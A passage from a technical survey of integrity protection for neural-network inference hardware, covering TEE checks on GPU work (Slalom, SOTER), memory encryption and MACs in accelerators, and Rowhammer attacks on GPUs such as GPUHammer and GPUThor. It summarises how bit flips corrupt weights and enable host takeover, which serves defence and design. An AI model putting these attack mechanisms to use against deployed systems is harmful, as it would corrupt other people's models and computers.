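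If only integrity matters, the GPU can run the whole network and then send the results of all the layers to the TEE, which repeats the nonlinear operations and checks each linear layer. If the input must also stay secret, the two have to exchange data at every layer. The TEE adds a random vector m to the input x and sends x + m to the GPU, which multiplies it by the layer's weights W and returns xW + mW. The TEE subtracts mW, which it computed in advance, applies the nonlinear operation and hides the new input with another random vector. The GPU cannot start the next layer until it receives this masked input. Slalom does not hide the weights from the GPU in either case.

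### How fast Slalom was

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom with an Intel desktop processor and an NVIDIA Titan Xp GPU. Using the GPU and checking its results multiplied throughput by up to 20.3 for VGG16, 6.6 to 14.4 for ResNet models, and 3.6 for the standard MobileNet, compared with running the whole model in the enclave. Also hiding the input from the GPU reduced the gain for VGG16 to 10.7 times.

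VGG16 did not fit in the enclave's small memory, which made the comparison more favourable to Slalom in some tests. But the method also saved time on the same processor without SGX, where memory was not a problem. There, the check made VGG16 up to 19.5 times as fast as computing everything on the processor, and MobileNet up to 8.9 times as fast.

Slalom was much slower than an unprotected GPU. A 3.6-fold gain raises MobileNet's throughput from 16 to about 58 images a second, about one-sixteenth of the GPU's 900. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would have helped little. Each image takes about 17 ms on average, so a car camera recording 15 frames a second would leave enough time to process each frame before the next arrived. But Tramèr and Boneh measured throughput, so their results do not show how long the slowest images would take.

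### SOTER's hidden tests

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022), a later design for devices outside the model owner's control, also hides the weights from the GPU. It multiplies the weights of each layer sent to the GPU by a secret number, and the TEE divides the result by that number to recover the correct output. By default, each suitable operation has an 80% chance of going to the GPU, and the rest stay in the TEE.

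SOTER checks the GPU by mixing test inputs with the real data. At start-up, the TEE runs 10 random inputs through each operation it will send to the GPU and stores the outputs. For example, if it has stored F(a) and F(b), it can later send 3a − 2b and check that the GPU returns 3F(a) − 2F(b), without running the operation itself. Each test uses new random multipliers, and Shen and colleagues intended the GPU to be unable to tell a test from real data.

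The table shows the average time, in milliseconds, for each part of an inference over 10,000 inputs, measured with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti GPU.

| Model | TEE | GPU | Transfers | Integrity check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.88 |
| VGG19, images | 25.38 | 14.24 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 45.01 |
| Transformer, translation | 439.52 | 204.93 | 41.52 | 73.77 | 759.74 |

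The integrity check takes 10 to 12% of the total time in these three models. The share is less certain for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, because their reported parts add up to 13 and 4 ms more than the reported totals. Even without the check, VGG19 would take about 40 ms, mostly because of the work in the TEE. Running the whole model in the TEE took about 1.2 to 4 times as long as SOTER, depending on the model. SOTER was 3 to 27% slower than AegisDNN, which has no integrity check and leaves some weights readable on the GPU.

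Shen and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the weights on the GPU. SOTER detected all of them, 99.9% within ten tests, and raised no false alarms. Ten independent tests would detect 99.9% of changes even if each test had a 50% chance of finding a change, so a wrong answer could leave the device before SOTER detects the attack.

Freivalds' check verifies the actual result, whereas SOTER tests the same operation on another input. The experiment used lasting changes to the weights, which affect both tests and real data. An attacker who could recognise the tests would answer them correctly and falsify only the real results.

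### Why reused noise weakens the protection

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker can learn to recognise SOTER's tests. The TEE builds every test from the same small set of stored inputs, with different multipliers, so the tests share a pattern that real data lacks. An attacker who watches enough traffic between the TEE and the GPU can find this pattern. Similar reuse in systems that hide weights can let an attacker recover the weights.

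A larger stored set only delayed the attacks, and using a random part of the set for each test did not stop them. Saini and colleagues simulated the protocols and, for the integrity attack, assumed that the real data followed a simple statistical distribution. But the weakness comes from reusing the stored set, so better code or a more secure TEE would not remove it.

The proposed remedy is to use fresh random noise for every query. The TEE also needs the result of applying the GPU's operation to that noise, which is slow to compute inside the TEE. In tests with Llama-3 8B, a design that hides the weights took 3.61 seconds to produce the first token with reused noise and 187 seconds with fresh noise. Across the tests, fresh noise was 37 to 55 times slower.

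Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could prepare batches of single-use noise and send them to the device. The device would then depend on the network and on having enough noise stored. They consider designing a protocol that is fast and never reuses secrets an open problem.

The attack does not apply directly to Slalom. Slalom reuses its checking vector r but keeps it inside the TEE, so the GPU has nothing to collect. The vectors that hide Slalom's inputs reach the GPU as part of the masked data, but Slalom uses each only once. Preparing them takes time and storage before requests arrive, so this method suits irregular traffic with quiet periods.

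### Language models

Partial shielding is a poor choice for a fast language model if a confidential GPU is available. In tests by Saini and colleagues, Llama-3 8B produced 240 tokens a second on an unprotected GPU but only 18 with partial shielding, even with reused noise. Their TEE code used a single thread, so a multithreaded version could be faster. Still, the slowdown was far greater than the few per cent that Chrapek and colleagues measured on a confidential H100.

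Slalom's method is also harder to apply to attention, which multiplies together values computed from the current text. The TEE therefore cannot prepare the whole check at start-up, as it can for fixed weights. Attention also includes nonlinear steps, and its data grows with the length of the conversation.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes VeriAttn to reduce this work. The GPU performs the main linear and nonlinear parts of attention, and the TEE verifies the results. During prefill, the system overlaps successive stages so that the TEE and the GPU spend less time waiting for each other. During decoding, it divides the key-value cache between them. The paper reports lower latency than earlier methods of checking a GPU's work.

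### Checking before or after the answer leaves

If the TEE checks every layer before releasing an answer, it will almost certainly catch a wrong result. A car, for example, could hold back a braking command until the check passes. The deadline must then allow for the full checking time and, if the check fails, for repeating the calculation or switching to a fallback.

Checking an answer after delivering it adds little delay, but someone may act on a wrong answer before the check finds it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for language models. The provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, and a verifier later repeats the calculation and compares its values with the fingerprint. The comparison tolerates the small rounding differences between types of GPU. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model,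 prompt or numerical precision without false alarms, and checking was much faster than the original inference.

*FlashProve-Next* explains that methods of this kind work when the verifier has the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random seed that the model used to choose its words. The customer of a closed commercial model does not have the weights. An auditor with access to them could do the check instead, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

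*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit proprietary models in the cloud, describes a conflict between thorough checking and low overhead. An auditor can reduce the work by checking a random sample of answers. If the auditor checks 1% of them and every check is reliable, the chance of catching a provider who falsifies m answers is

1 − 0.99^m.

The chance of detecting at least one false answer is 95% if there are 300 but only 1% if there is one. Sampling can therefore expose a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs to change only one fraud score or braking decision.

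A chatbot could display each token immediately, check it while the next few are generated, and stop the reply if the check failed. The check would not delay the first token, but the user might see a few wrong words. The TEE would still have to check tokens as fast as the GPU produces them, or the unchecked part of the reply would keep growing.

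## Building memory protection into the accelerator

A chip designer can give the accelerator its own keys and checking circuits, so that it doesn't depend on a TEE elsewhere to check its work. Most of these designs are for neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips, or parts of chips, built for neural-network arithmetic. The designer trusts everything on the chip and assumes an attacker can read, change or replay anything outside it. A model's weights and intermediate results are usually too large to stay on the chip, so they travel to and from outside memory during every inference, and the chip has to encrypt and check them each time. Encryption adds little delay. Most of the slowdown comes from fetching the MACs and version numbers, which are also too large to stay on the chip.

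### One write and one read

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the scheme that secure processors normally use. For each block of memory, usually 64 bytes, the chip computes

pad = AES_k(address, version number)

encrypted data = data XOR pad

MAC = H_k′(encrypted data, address, version number)

AES is a standard cipher, used here to turn the address and version number into a pad of random-looking bits. H is a keyed hash function with its own key. XOR flips each data bit where the pad has a 1, so applying the same pad again restores the data. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads, each generated from its own address.

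The chip must never use a pad twice. If it encrypted two values a and b with the same pad, an attacker could XOR the encrypted values and obtain a XOR b. The address gives each location different pads, and the version number changes them at every write.

When the car's detector finishes a layer and writes a block of results to memory, the chip takes these steps:

1. It fetches the block's version number, unless a small cache on the chip already holds it, and checks the number against the integrity tree.
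2. It adds one to the version number, computes the pads and encrypts the data.
3. It computes the MAC.
4. It writes out the encrypted data and the MAC, then updates the version number and the tree above it. With a cache, it can delay the last update until it needs the space.

The next layer reads the block back:

1. The chip requests the encrypted data, the MAC and the version number.
2. It checks the version number against the node above it in the tree, and continues upwards until it reaches a node it has already verified or the root on the chip.
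3. It computes the pads and decrypts the data.
4. It recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one.

Without the tree, an attacker could replay an old block together with its old MAC and version number.

The chip can compute the pads while it waits for the data. *TNPU* assumes in its simulations that a pad takes 10 clock cycles, the XOR takes one, and the memory takes 100 to respond. Decryption then adds a single cycle if the version number is already in the cache. Otherwise, the chip has to fetch and verify the version number before it can start on the pad.

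A deep tree can slow down memory reads. Suppose the chip protects 16 GB with a tree like the one in Lee and colleagues' baseline, where each 64-byte node holds 64 counters. The 268 million data blocks need about 4 million nodes for their version numbers. The levels above have 65,536, 1,024 and 16 nodes, with the root on the chip. In the worst case, reading one data block takes six memory accesses: one for the data, one for the MAC and four for the tree. On an ordinary processor, caches avoid most of these accesses because programs often reuse the same data. Caches help less with a neural network, because the chip reads a long stream of weights and may not need the same ones again until the next inference.

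### What the extra traffic costs

An 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte block adds 8/64, or 12.5%, to the memory traffic. One MAC for every 512 bytes adds 8/512, or about 1.6%. Intel's original SGX also stores a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block, which adds another 11%, not counting the tree nodes.

For a hypothetical model that moves 40 MB per inference over a 20 GB/s memory connection, the transfers take 2 ms without protection.

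| Stored alongside the data | Extra traffic | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| 8-byte MAC per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 0.03 ms |
| 8-byte MAC per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 0.25 ms |
| 8-byte MAC and 7-byte version number per 64 bytes | 23.4% | 0.47 ms |

The extra traffic slows inference when memory is the bottleneck. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, some of that traffic can overlap with the calculation. The percentages also assume that the chip uses every MAC it fetches. Memory typically delivers 64 bytes at a time, so a request for one MAC also brings seven neighbouring ones. Fetching the MAC for an isolated read of a single block therefore doubles the traffic.

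### Version numbers the chip can calculate

A general-purpose processor has to store its version numbers because a program can write to any block at any time. A neural network follows a known schedule, so an accelerator can work out the version numbers instead of storing them. The weights don't change during inference, so they can all keep the same version number. If the chip writes each layer's output once per image, the image number and layer number together make a version number that never repeats.

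For example, when the car's detector processes image 42, the chip writes the output of layer 2 with version (42, 2). To read it back, the chip calculates the same version from its own counters. If an attacker has replaced the output with the one from image 41, the check fails because the old MAC was computed with version (41, 2). The chip stores no version numbers off-chip, so it needs no tree to protect them, but it still has to store and fetch the MACs.

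Hua and colleagues give two conditions for this method. Each write to an address must use a new version number, and each read must use the number from the latest write to that address. Reads can happen in any order, which is useful for mixture-of-experts models because the choice of experts varies by token but the weights stay constant.

A key-value cache needs more bookkeeping because, although the model writes each entry only once, the serving software later reuses the memory for another conversation. The chip could keep one version number for each 1 MB of cache. For a 64 GB cache, 8-byte version numbers would take 512 KB, which could fit on a large chip. Keeping a 7-byte number for every 64-byte block instead would take 7 GB. The chip must also switch to a new encryption key whenever its counters return to zero, for example after a restart, so that it doesn't reuse old encryption pads.

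### MgX, GuardNN and TNPU

MgX combines calculated version numbers with larger MAC blocks that match the amount of data the accelerator moves at a time. Hua and colleagues evaluated it using CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx, as the baseline. Encryption and integrity protection together slowed inference by less than 1%, compared with 20 to 30% for the general-purpose scheme. They also found that a video decoder and an accelerator for genome data could calculate their own version numbers.

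*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) goes further by removing the main processor from the TCB. The processor still schedules the work, but the accelerator has no instruction that outputs private data unencrypted. The accelerator keeps the counters for writing, and the processor supplies the version numbers for reading. A malicious processor could supply an old version number with the matching old data, and the MAC would still be valid. The accelerator therefore hashes every instruction with its arguments and signs the hash along with the output, so a user who checks the signature can detect an altered instruction sequence.

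Hua and colleagues tested GuardNN's encryption in a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. Encryption slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, and adding a fourth AES engine cut the largest slowdown to 1.9%. They tested integrity protection only in a simulation of a chip modelled on Google's first TPU. GuardNN's encryption and integrity protection together increased memory traffic by 2.4% on average, compared with 35.3% for a scheme modelled on Intel's.

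The Intel-style scheme made inference take 1.25 times as long. GuardNN's slowdown is less clear. The paper's text gives an average overhead of 1.05%, but its results table gives a factor of 1.05 for the classifier VGG-16, which the paper also describes as 5%. The average may therefore also be a factor of 1.05, so 5% is the safer overhead for a designer to assume.

Signing the output can take longer than running the model. Signing took 4.8 ms on the FPGA's small built-in processor, while the fastest 8-bit prototype running AlexNet classified 249 images a second, or one every 4 ms. Even for VGG, the slowest of the four classifiers, 4.8 ms is 13% of the 36 ms that the fastest prototype needed for each image, although Hua and colleagues call the time for such instructions negligible. For a faster model, the accelerator could instead send the output with a MAC made from the key it already shares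 with the user. This would be much quicker, but a MAC cannot prove the result to anyone who does not have the key.

TNPU is a design for an NPU that shares a chip and memory with the main processor, as in many phones. Software in a processor enclave keeps a table with one version number for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's output) and sends the right number with each command that moves data. The table takes 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB at most, so it fits easily in a 128 MB region that still has an integrity tree.

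If a tensor is too large for the NPU's own memory, the software divides it into tiles and gives each tile a version number. For example, when the NPU multiplies two matrices that are each divided into four tiles, it updates every tile of the result twice. All four tiles then have the same version number, so the software can go back to using a single number for the whole tensor.

Lee and colleagues simulated 14 models on two NPUs with encryption and integrity protection. A tree-based scheme slowed the smaller NPU by 21.1% and the larger one by 17.3%, while TNPU slowed them by 9.0% and 8.6%. The two models with the most scattered memory accesses benefited most from TNPU. Their slowdown fell from 52.2% and 44.0% to 9.4% and 10.2%. TNPU also performed better when several NPUs shared the same caches, as they might in a car that runs several models at once.

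TNPU depends on more trusted software than GuardNN because it keeps the version table and runs the NPU's driver in enclaves on the main processor. It also stores a MAC for every 64 bytes, which causes most of the remaining slowdown.

### Larger blocks and overlapping tiles

With larger blocks, the chip needs fewer MACs, but it has to load a whole block to check its MAC, even if it needs only a few bytes. Neural networks often read only part of a block, because image tiles can overlap and one layer may divide its output differently from the way the next layer reads it.

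Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Obsidian*, therefore choose the block size separately for each layer. Their software estimates the total memory traffic for every candidate size, allowing for extra data that becomes useful later. This first stage of their method cut latency by 20.5% for a simulated cloud accelerator and 8.4% for a small device. Block size accounts for only part of the gain, because the software also optimises the tiling and two other steps included in the baseline, disguising memory traffic and clearing on-chip memory between users.

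*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler calculation to find a block size that suits both layers. It takes the greatest common divisor of the lengths of the overlapping and remaining parts of the tiles. Suppose one layer writes tiles of 12 rows, the next reads tiles of 8 rows, and a pair of tiles overlaps by 4 rows. The parts outside the overlap are 8 and 4 rows long, and the greatest common divisor of 8, 4 and 4 is 4. Blocks of 4 rows therefore fit exactly into both tiles and the overlap.

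*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of block size in simulations of two chips, one modelled on Google's first TPU and the other on the NPU in a Samsung phone processor. The simulations ran 13 models, including image classifiers, speech recognition and a transformer. The table gives the average slowdown from encryption and integrity protection together.

| Scheme | Server chip | Phone chip |
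|---|---|---|
| SGX-style tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.04% | 21.10% |
| MgX-style, 64-byte blocks | 10.93% | 10.95% |
| SGX-style tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.49% | 5.84% |
| MgX-style, 512-byte blocks | 4.28% | 2.90% |
| SeDA | under 1% | close to zero |

In these tests, increasing the block size helped more than removing the tree. The tree-based scheme with 512-byte blocks was faster than the MgX-style scheme with 64-byte blocks. Even with large blocks, the MgX-style scheme was slower than Hua and colleagues reported for MgX itself. The two evaluations used different hardware and models, and the developers of a competing design ran the later one.

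Larger blocks also save less traffic than simple division suggests. With 64-byte blocks, the MgX-style scheme added 12.51% to traffic on the server chip, almost exactly the calculated 12.5%. For 512-byte blocks, the paper gives 3.59% as a reduction, but the slowdown figures suggest that it may be the remaining overhead. Either way, the extra traffic is more than double the calculated 1.6%. Loading whole blocks when only a few bytes are needed would explain the difference.

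### One MAC for a whole layer

SeDA XORs the MACs of all the blocks in a layer to produce a single layer MAC. The order of the MACs does not affect the XOR, so an attacker could otherwise swap two blocks without changing the layer MAC. SeDA prevents this by including each block's address, version number and position in the layer when it computes the block's MAC.

The layer MACs are small enough to stay on the chip. Even with these MACs in off-chip memory, SeDA added only 0.12% to the server chip's traffic and 0.03% to the phone chip's. The claimed performance gain of just over 12% does not match SeDA's gain over any single scheme in the table. Compared with the best older scheme, the MgX style with 512-byte blocks, the gain is about 4% on the server chip and 3% on the phone chip.

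The 2026 paper repeats these performance results, so it does not confirm them independently. It adds measurements of the energy used for memory access and claims an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency. That figure matches the drop in the energy that protection adds on the phone chip, from 12.9% for the MgX-style scheme with 64-byte blocks to 1.6%. Total energy for memory access would fall by only about 10%.

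### When the check finishes after the calculation

A chip cannot verify a MAC until it has received all the data the MAC covers. At 20 GB/s, 64 bytes arrive in 3 nanoseconds (ns) and 512 bytes in 26 ns, so the choice between these sizes hardly affects latency. A 1 MB block takes about 50 µs, and if one MAC covered the entire 40 MB model in the earlier example, the chip could not verify it until about 2 ms had passed.

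The chip can hold the data until the check passes, which requires enough internal memory for the whole block. Alternatively, it can start calculating immediately and withhold the final output until every check has passed, so an attacker's change wastes some computation but never reaches the brakes.

The deadline must allow time to repeat the inference if a late check fails. If a model takes 2 ms and the chip detects an error at the end, repeating the inference brings the total to at least 4 ms. With 20 equally long layers and a check after each one, the chip would detect the error within about 0.1 ms of starting the affected layer.

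SeDA and the 2026 design also offer a single MAC for all the model's weights, which takes up the least space but which the chip can check only when the inference ends. This does not suit a mixture-of-experts model, because the chip reads only some experts for each token and so would lack part of the data needed to check the MAC. A separate MAC for each expert would solve this.

### Language models on a separate NPU

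*SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues) addresses an NPU that has its own memory and connects to the main processor over PCIe. To speed up the calculation, a compiler often reorders the weights as it sends them to the NPU. This changes their addresses, so the MACs the processor computed no longer match. Earlier designs recompute the MACs after the transfer.

SecNPU avoids this with a small table of the original addresses. If six 1 MB pieces are stored in the order 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 4, the NPU looks up the original address of each piece and uses it to check the existing MAC. The main processor normally works with 64-byte blocks, so its software combines eight MACs into one for 512 bytes. The NPU has eight MAC circuits and can check all eight parts of a 512-byte block at once.

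Peng and colleagues simulated language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters running on a chip modelled on Google's first TPU. They report that SecNPU made protected inference 1.51 times as fast as a design based on TNPU and 1.22 times as fast as one based on the more recent TensorTEE. SecNPU was 13.3% slower than the chip without protection. From a detailed circuit design, they estimate that SecNPU needs 1.63% more chip area and 6.6% more power.

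The comparison with TNPU is unfavourable to the older design because TNPU was meant for an NPU on the same chip as the processor, where Lee and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 9%. On a separate NPU, the TNPU-style design had to send every check to the main processor, and its slowdown rose to 70.9%. The 22% gain over TensorTEE is therefore more useful for choosing a design for a separate NPU.

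SecNPU also shortens the wait for the first token. In the earlier designs, preparing the protected data took 60 to 75% of the start-up time. SecNPU transfers the MACs during prefill, when the memory has capacity to spare, and checks them during decoding. Start-up was 1.61 times as fast as with the TensorTEE-style design. But the NPU computes the first token from data it has not yet verified. To avoid sending a corrupted token, it would have to hold the first one back until the checks finish, losing some of the time saved.

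### Encrypting as fast as the memory

The chip also needs enough AES circuits to keep up with its memory. Hua and colleagues estimated that GuardNN would need 344 small AES engines to match the first TPU's memory speed of 34 GB/s, adding 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power. Matching 1 TB/s would require about 10,000 of these engines, which would take up 31 mm² and use 39 watts on the same 28-nanometre process. A modern process would reduce both figures, but current data-centre GPUs have memory speeds of several terabytes a second.

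SeDA uses a single AES engine to compute one pad for each block. It cannot use that pad for every 16-byte piece, because neural-network data contains many zeros, and encrypting zeros produces the pad itself. SeDA therefore creates the other pads by XORing the first one with AES's round keys, which the cipher derives from its main key.

This method has its own weakness. Any two pads in a block differ by the XOR of two round keys, and that difference is the same in every block that uses the same pair. An attacker who correctly guesses that two pieces of a block contain only zeros can XOR their encrypted values to get this difference. If the two round keys are successive keys in AES-128, the attacker can then calculate the main key. The scheme in the 2026 paper uses random combinations of round keys, but its pads are still related in the same way. Xuan and colleagues argue that each pad looks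 random on its own, but that does not make the pads in a block independent. The MACs use a separate key, so integrity protection could survive, but a designer who also needs confidentiality should use ordinary AES pads.

### From simulations to products

None of the results for calculated version numbers comes from a commercial chip. GuardNN's FPGA prototype did not include integrity protection, and the integrity results for GuardNN, TNPU, SeDA and SecNPU all come from versions of the SCALE-Sim simulator. An error in how it models memory could affect all four. The results are also averages over complete inferences, so they do not show how often a cache miss or competing memory traffic would make one image late.

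The simulated chips are slow by current standards. Peng and colleagues list a memory speed of 20 GB/s with four channels. At that speed, reading a 9-billion-parameter model with one byte per weight would take 0.45 seconds for each token, or 0.11 seconds if the 20 GB/s is per channel. Both times are far above the 15 ms allowed in the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test. The percentages may not hold on a chip with a hundred times the memory speed.

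Commercial products have less documented protection than these designs. Intel's original SGX had version numbers, MACs and a tree, but Lee and colleagues note that it protected only 128 MB, and that the later server version encrypts much more memory without this integrity protection. NVIDIA's H100 relies on access control, and its RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition relies on encryption, which by itself does not detect altered or replayed data. A buyer who needs protection against physical tampering should therefore ask the manufacturer whether the accelerator checks a MAC on every read, how it rejects old data, and whether it can release an output before the checks finish.

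## Detecting corrupted weights and computations while the model runs

Commercial GPUs rarely check a MAC on every memory read, so a running model usually depends on ECC and software checks. These have to catch weights that change after loading and arithmetic errors that occur even when the weights are correct.

### Why a few flipped bits matter far more than the rest

FP16, a common 16-bit format for weights, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

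± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024).

The number 0.5 has the exponent 01110, which is 14 in decimal. Flipping the exponent's top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes the value much less.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
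| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |

A neuron adds up many products, so a small change in one weight barely affects the sum. Suppose it adds 4,096 products of inputs around 1 and weights around 0.02, with random signs. The sum is typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. Flipping the top fraction bit of one weight changes the sum by 0.008, less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit instead turns 0.02 into about 1,311, roughly a thousand times the usual sum. The error then carries into later layers.

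The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which covers most weights in a typical model. Flipping it multiplies a weight smaller than 1 by 65,536 and turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or an invalid number. A flip does less damage to weights stored as 8-bit integers, because it can change them by at most half their range.

### GPUHammer

An attacker can cause such flips without permission to write to the victim's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed that this works on a separate graphics card. It reports eight flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

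Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1%, and four other classifiers fell just as far. Flipping a fraction bit instead lowered the first classifier's accuracy only from 80.26% to 80.24%. Even an exponent flip does not always ruin a model, because the large losses came from up to 50 attempts with each flip. Averaged over the five models, the relative loss of accuracy was 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

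This attack requires the attacker to share a GPU with the victim and ECC to be turned off. A confidential GPU serves only one confidential virtual machine, which keeps another tenant's data out of neighbouring memory rows. However, Lin and colleagues left attacks in that mode for future work. They found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they tested very few cards, and memory chips vary.

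### What ECC corrects, what it misses and what it costs

In the common type of ECC, at least four bit flips separate any two valid combinations of data and check bits. After one flip, only the original combination is a single flip away, so the hardware restores it. After two flips, several valid combinations can be equally close, so the hardware reports an error that it cannot repair. After three flips, the nearest valid combination may be the wrong one, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit to reach it and passes on false data without a warning.

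The overhead of check bits depends on where the memory stores them. With GDDR6, the GPU keeps them in a reserved part of ordinary memory and uses bandwidth to fetch them. Lin and colleagues report that on the A6000 this takes up 6.25% of memory capacity, or 3 GB, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. In the earlier example with a 20 ms deadline, a 10% slowdown of the 14 ms base would raise the total from 18.3 to 19.7 ms, leaving a margin of only 0.3 ms.

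HBM in data-centre GPUs such as the H100, and the newer GDDR7, have ECC inside the memory chips. This on-die ECC works by default, and its check bits do not take up bandwidth between the memory and the GPU. But it makes errors less visible, so an operator may get less warning that a chip is failing or under attack.

### GPUBreach and GPUThor

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack on GDDR6 memory that corrupts the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. The attacker can then read and change anything in GPU memory and take over the host computer. The attack works even with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. It bypasses the IOMMU through a flaw in the GPU driver and takes less than 20 seconds on an A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

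The team also changed one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA math library. This reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to about zero, with almost no effect on response time. The classifiers' weights were still correct, so checking only the weights would not have detected the change.

ECC stopped both attacks, and after GPUHammer NVIDIA had told users to make sure it was on for a list of cards from the Volta to the Blackwell generation (TechSpot, *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*). A stronger attack has since shown that ECC is not enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four GDDR6 workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they found 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

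ECC would have corrected more than 99% of these flips, because most were far enough apart. The reported rates imply roughly 190,000 flips across all the banks tested, but only 387 groups of 16 bytes contained two flips, and two groups contained three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three. These counts assume that the GPU protects each 16 bytes with one check byte. The standard code needs nine check bits for that much data, not eight, so the real arrangement may differ.

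The tests with ECC on are stronger evidence, but they cover only the A6000, because the other cards were rented from a provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it or restarts the machine, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. If every recovery took that long, the attacker could keep the GPU out of service a quarter of the time.

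The running program also continued for about 10 ms after the GPU detected a double flip, and it could use the corrupted data during that time. A fast model could deliver a wrong answer before the program ended. Holding every answer for 10 ms would prevent this, but it would use half of a 20 ms deadline.

Lin and colleagues also found a triple flip that ECC miscorrected without raising an alarm, and they used it to take control of the host. They found no flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tried. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that NVIDIA found none on GDDR6X or HBM2e either. The A100's ECC would not reliably stop triple flips if an attacker could cause them, but nobody in these studies has caused any flips on that card.

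### What NVIDIA now advises

NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), which supports a shared pool of research computers, passed it on to the pool's security contacts. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA recommends turning on both ECC and IOMMU isolation, using data-centre products where security matters most, and reviewing who shares each GPU. Operators should also watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the GPU permanently replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare.

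NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This holds for the version of GPUThor that uses double flips, which needed the IOMMU off. But with the miscorrected triple flip, Lin and colleagues took over the host even with the IOMMU on. For an inference service, keeping untrusted programs off the GPU is therefore more dependable than relying on the IOMMU.

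Monitoring corrected errors can expose a Rowhammer attack early, since many single-bit flips usually occur before a double-bit flip. But the A6000's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an undetected triple-bit flip does not trigger row remapping. An operator should therefore raise an alarm when the count starts to rise quickly rather than wait for a high total. Stronger ECC or better Rowhammer protection inside the memory would require new hardware.

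### Checksums over groups of weights

Software can detect changes that ECC misses. After the server verifies the model, it divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and stores the sums. While the model runs, the server recomputes the sums and compares them with the stored ones. Lin and colleagues mention checksums as a possible defence and cite RADAR, a 2021 design by Li, Rakin and colleagues that detects attacks on weights at run time and tries to recover the lost accuracy. Other proposals add honeypot neurons as decoys for an attacker.

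Suppose a group of four 8-bit weights, (12, −7, 30, 5), has the sum 40. If the top bit of the last weight flips, 5 becomes −123 and the sum becomes −88, so the check detects the error. A single flip always changes the sum. But if the top bit of −7 also flips, that weight becomes 121 and the sum returns to 40. Two flips cancel when they hit the same bit position in opposite directions. If flips are random, the probability of this is about 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, so a plain sum catches about 94% of double flips within a group.

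Secret multipliers make cancellation much less likely. The server picks a random number r_i for each position in the group and stores

s = r_1w_1 + r_2w_2 + … + r_nw_n (mod 65,521).

The modulus is a prime number that fits in two bytes. By the same argument as for Freivalds' check, a changed group has at most a 1 in 65,521 chance of passing. The server can treat every weight as one or more bytes, so the check also works for floating-point weights and needs no allowance for rounding.

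With 512 bytes in each group, the two-byte sums take up 0.4% of the model's size. Computing them adds very little arithmetic to an image classifier that uses each weight at thousands of positions in the image. A language model that answers one request at a time uses each weight only once per token, so the check can add almost as much arithmetic as the model needs. But such a model usually spends most of its time waiting for memory, and the check can use some of that time if it runs while the weights are already on the chip.

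When a check fails, the server can reload the affected group of weights from a verified copy. It can also set the whole group to zero, which is faster and usually does less harm than leaving one enormous corrupted weight in place. Either response keeps the service running, whereas an uncorrectable ECC error on an A6000 stops every program on the card.

### A checksum row for a matrix product

Algorithm-based fault tolerance detects multiplication errors, which checks on stored weights cannot detect, by carrying a checksum through the calculation. Before multiplying matrix A by matrix B, the program adds a row to A that contains the sum of each column. The extra row of the product should equal the column sums of the other rows.

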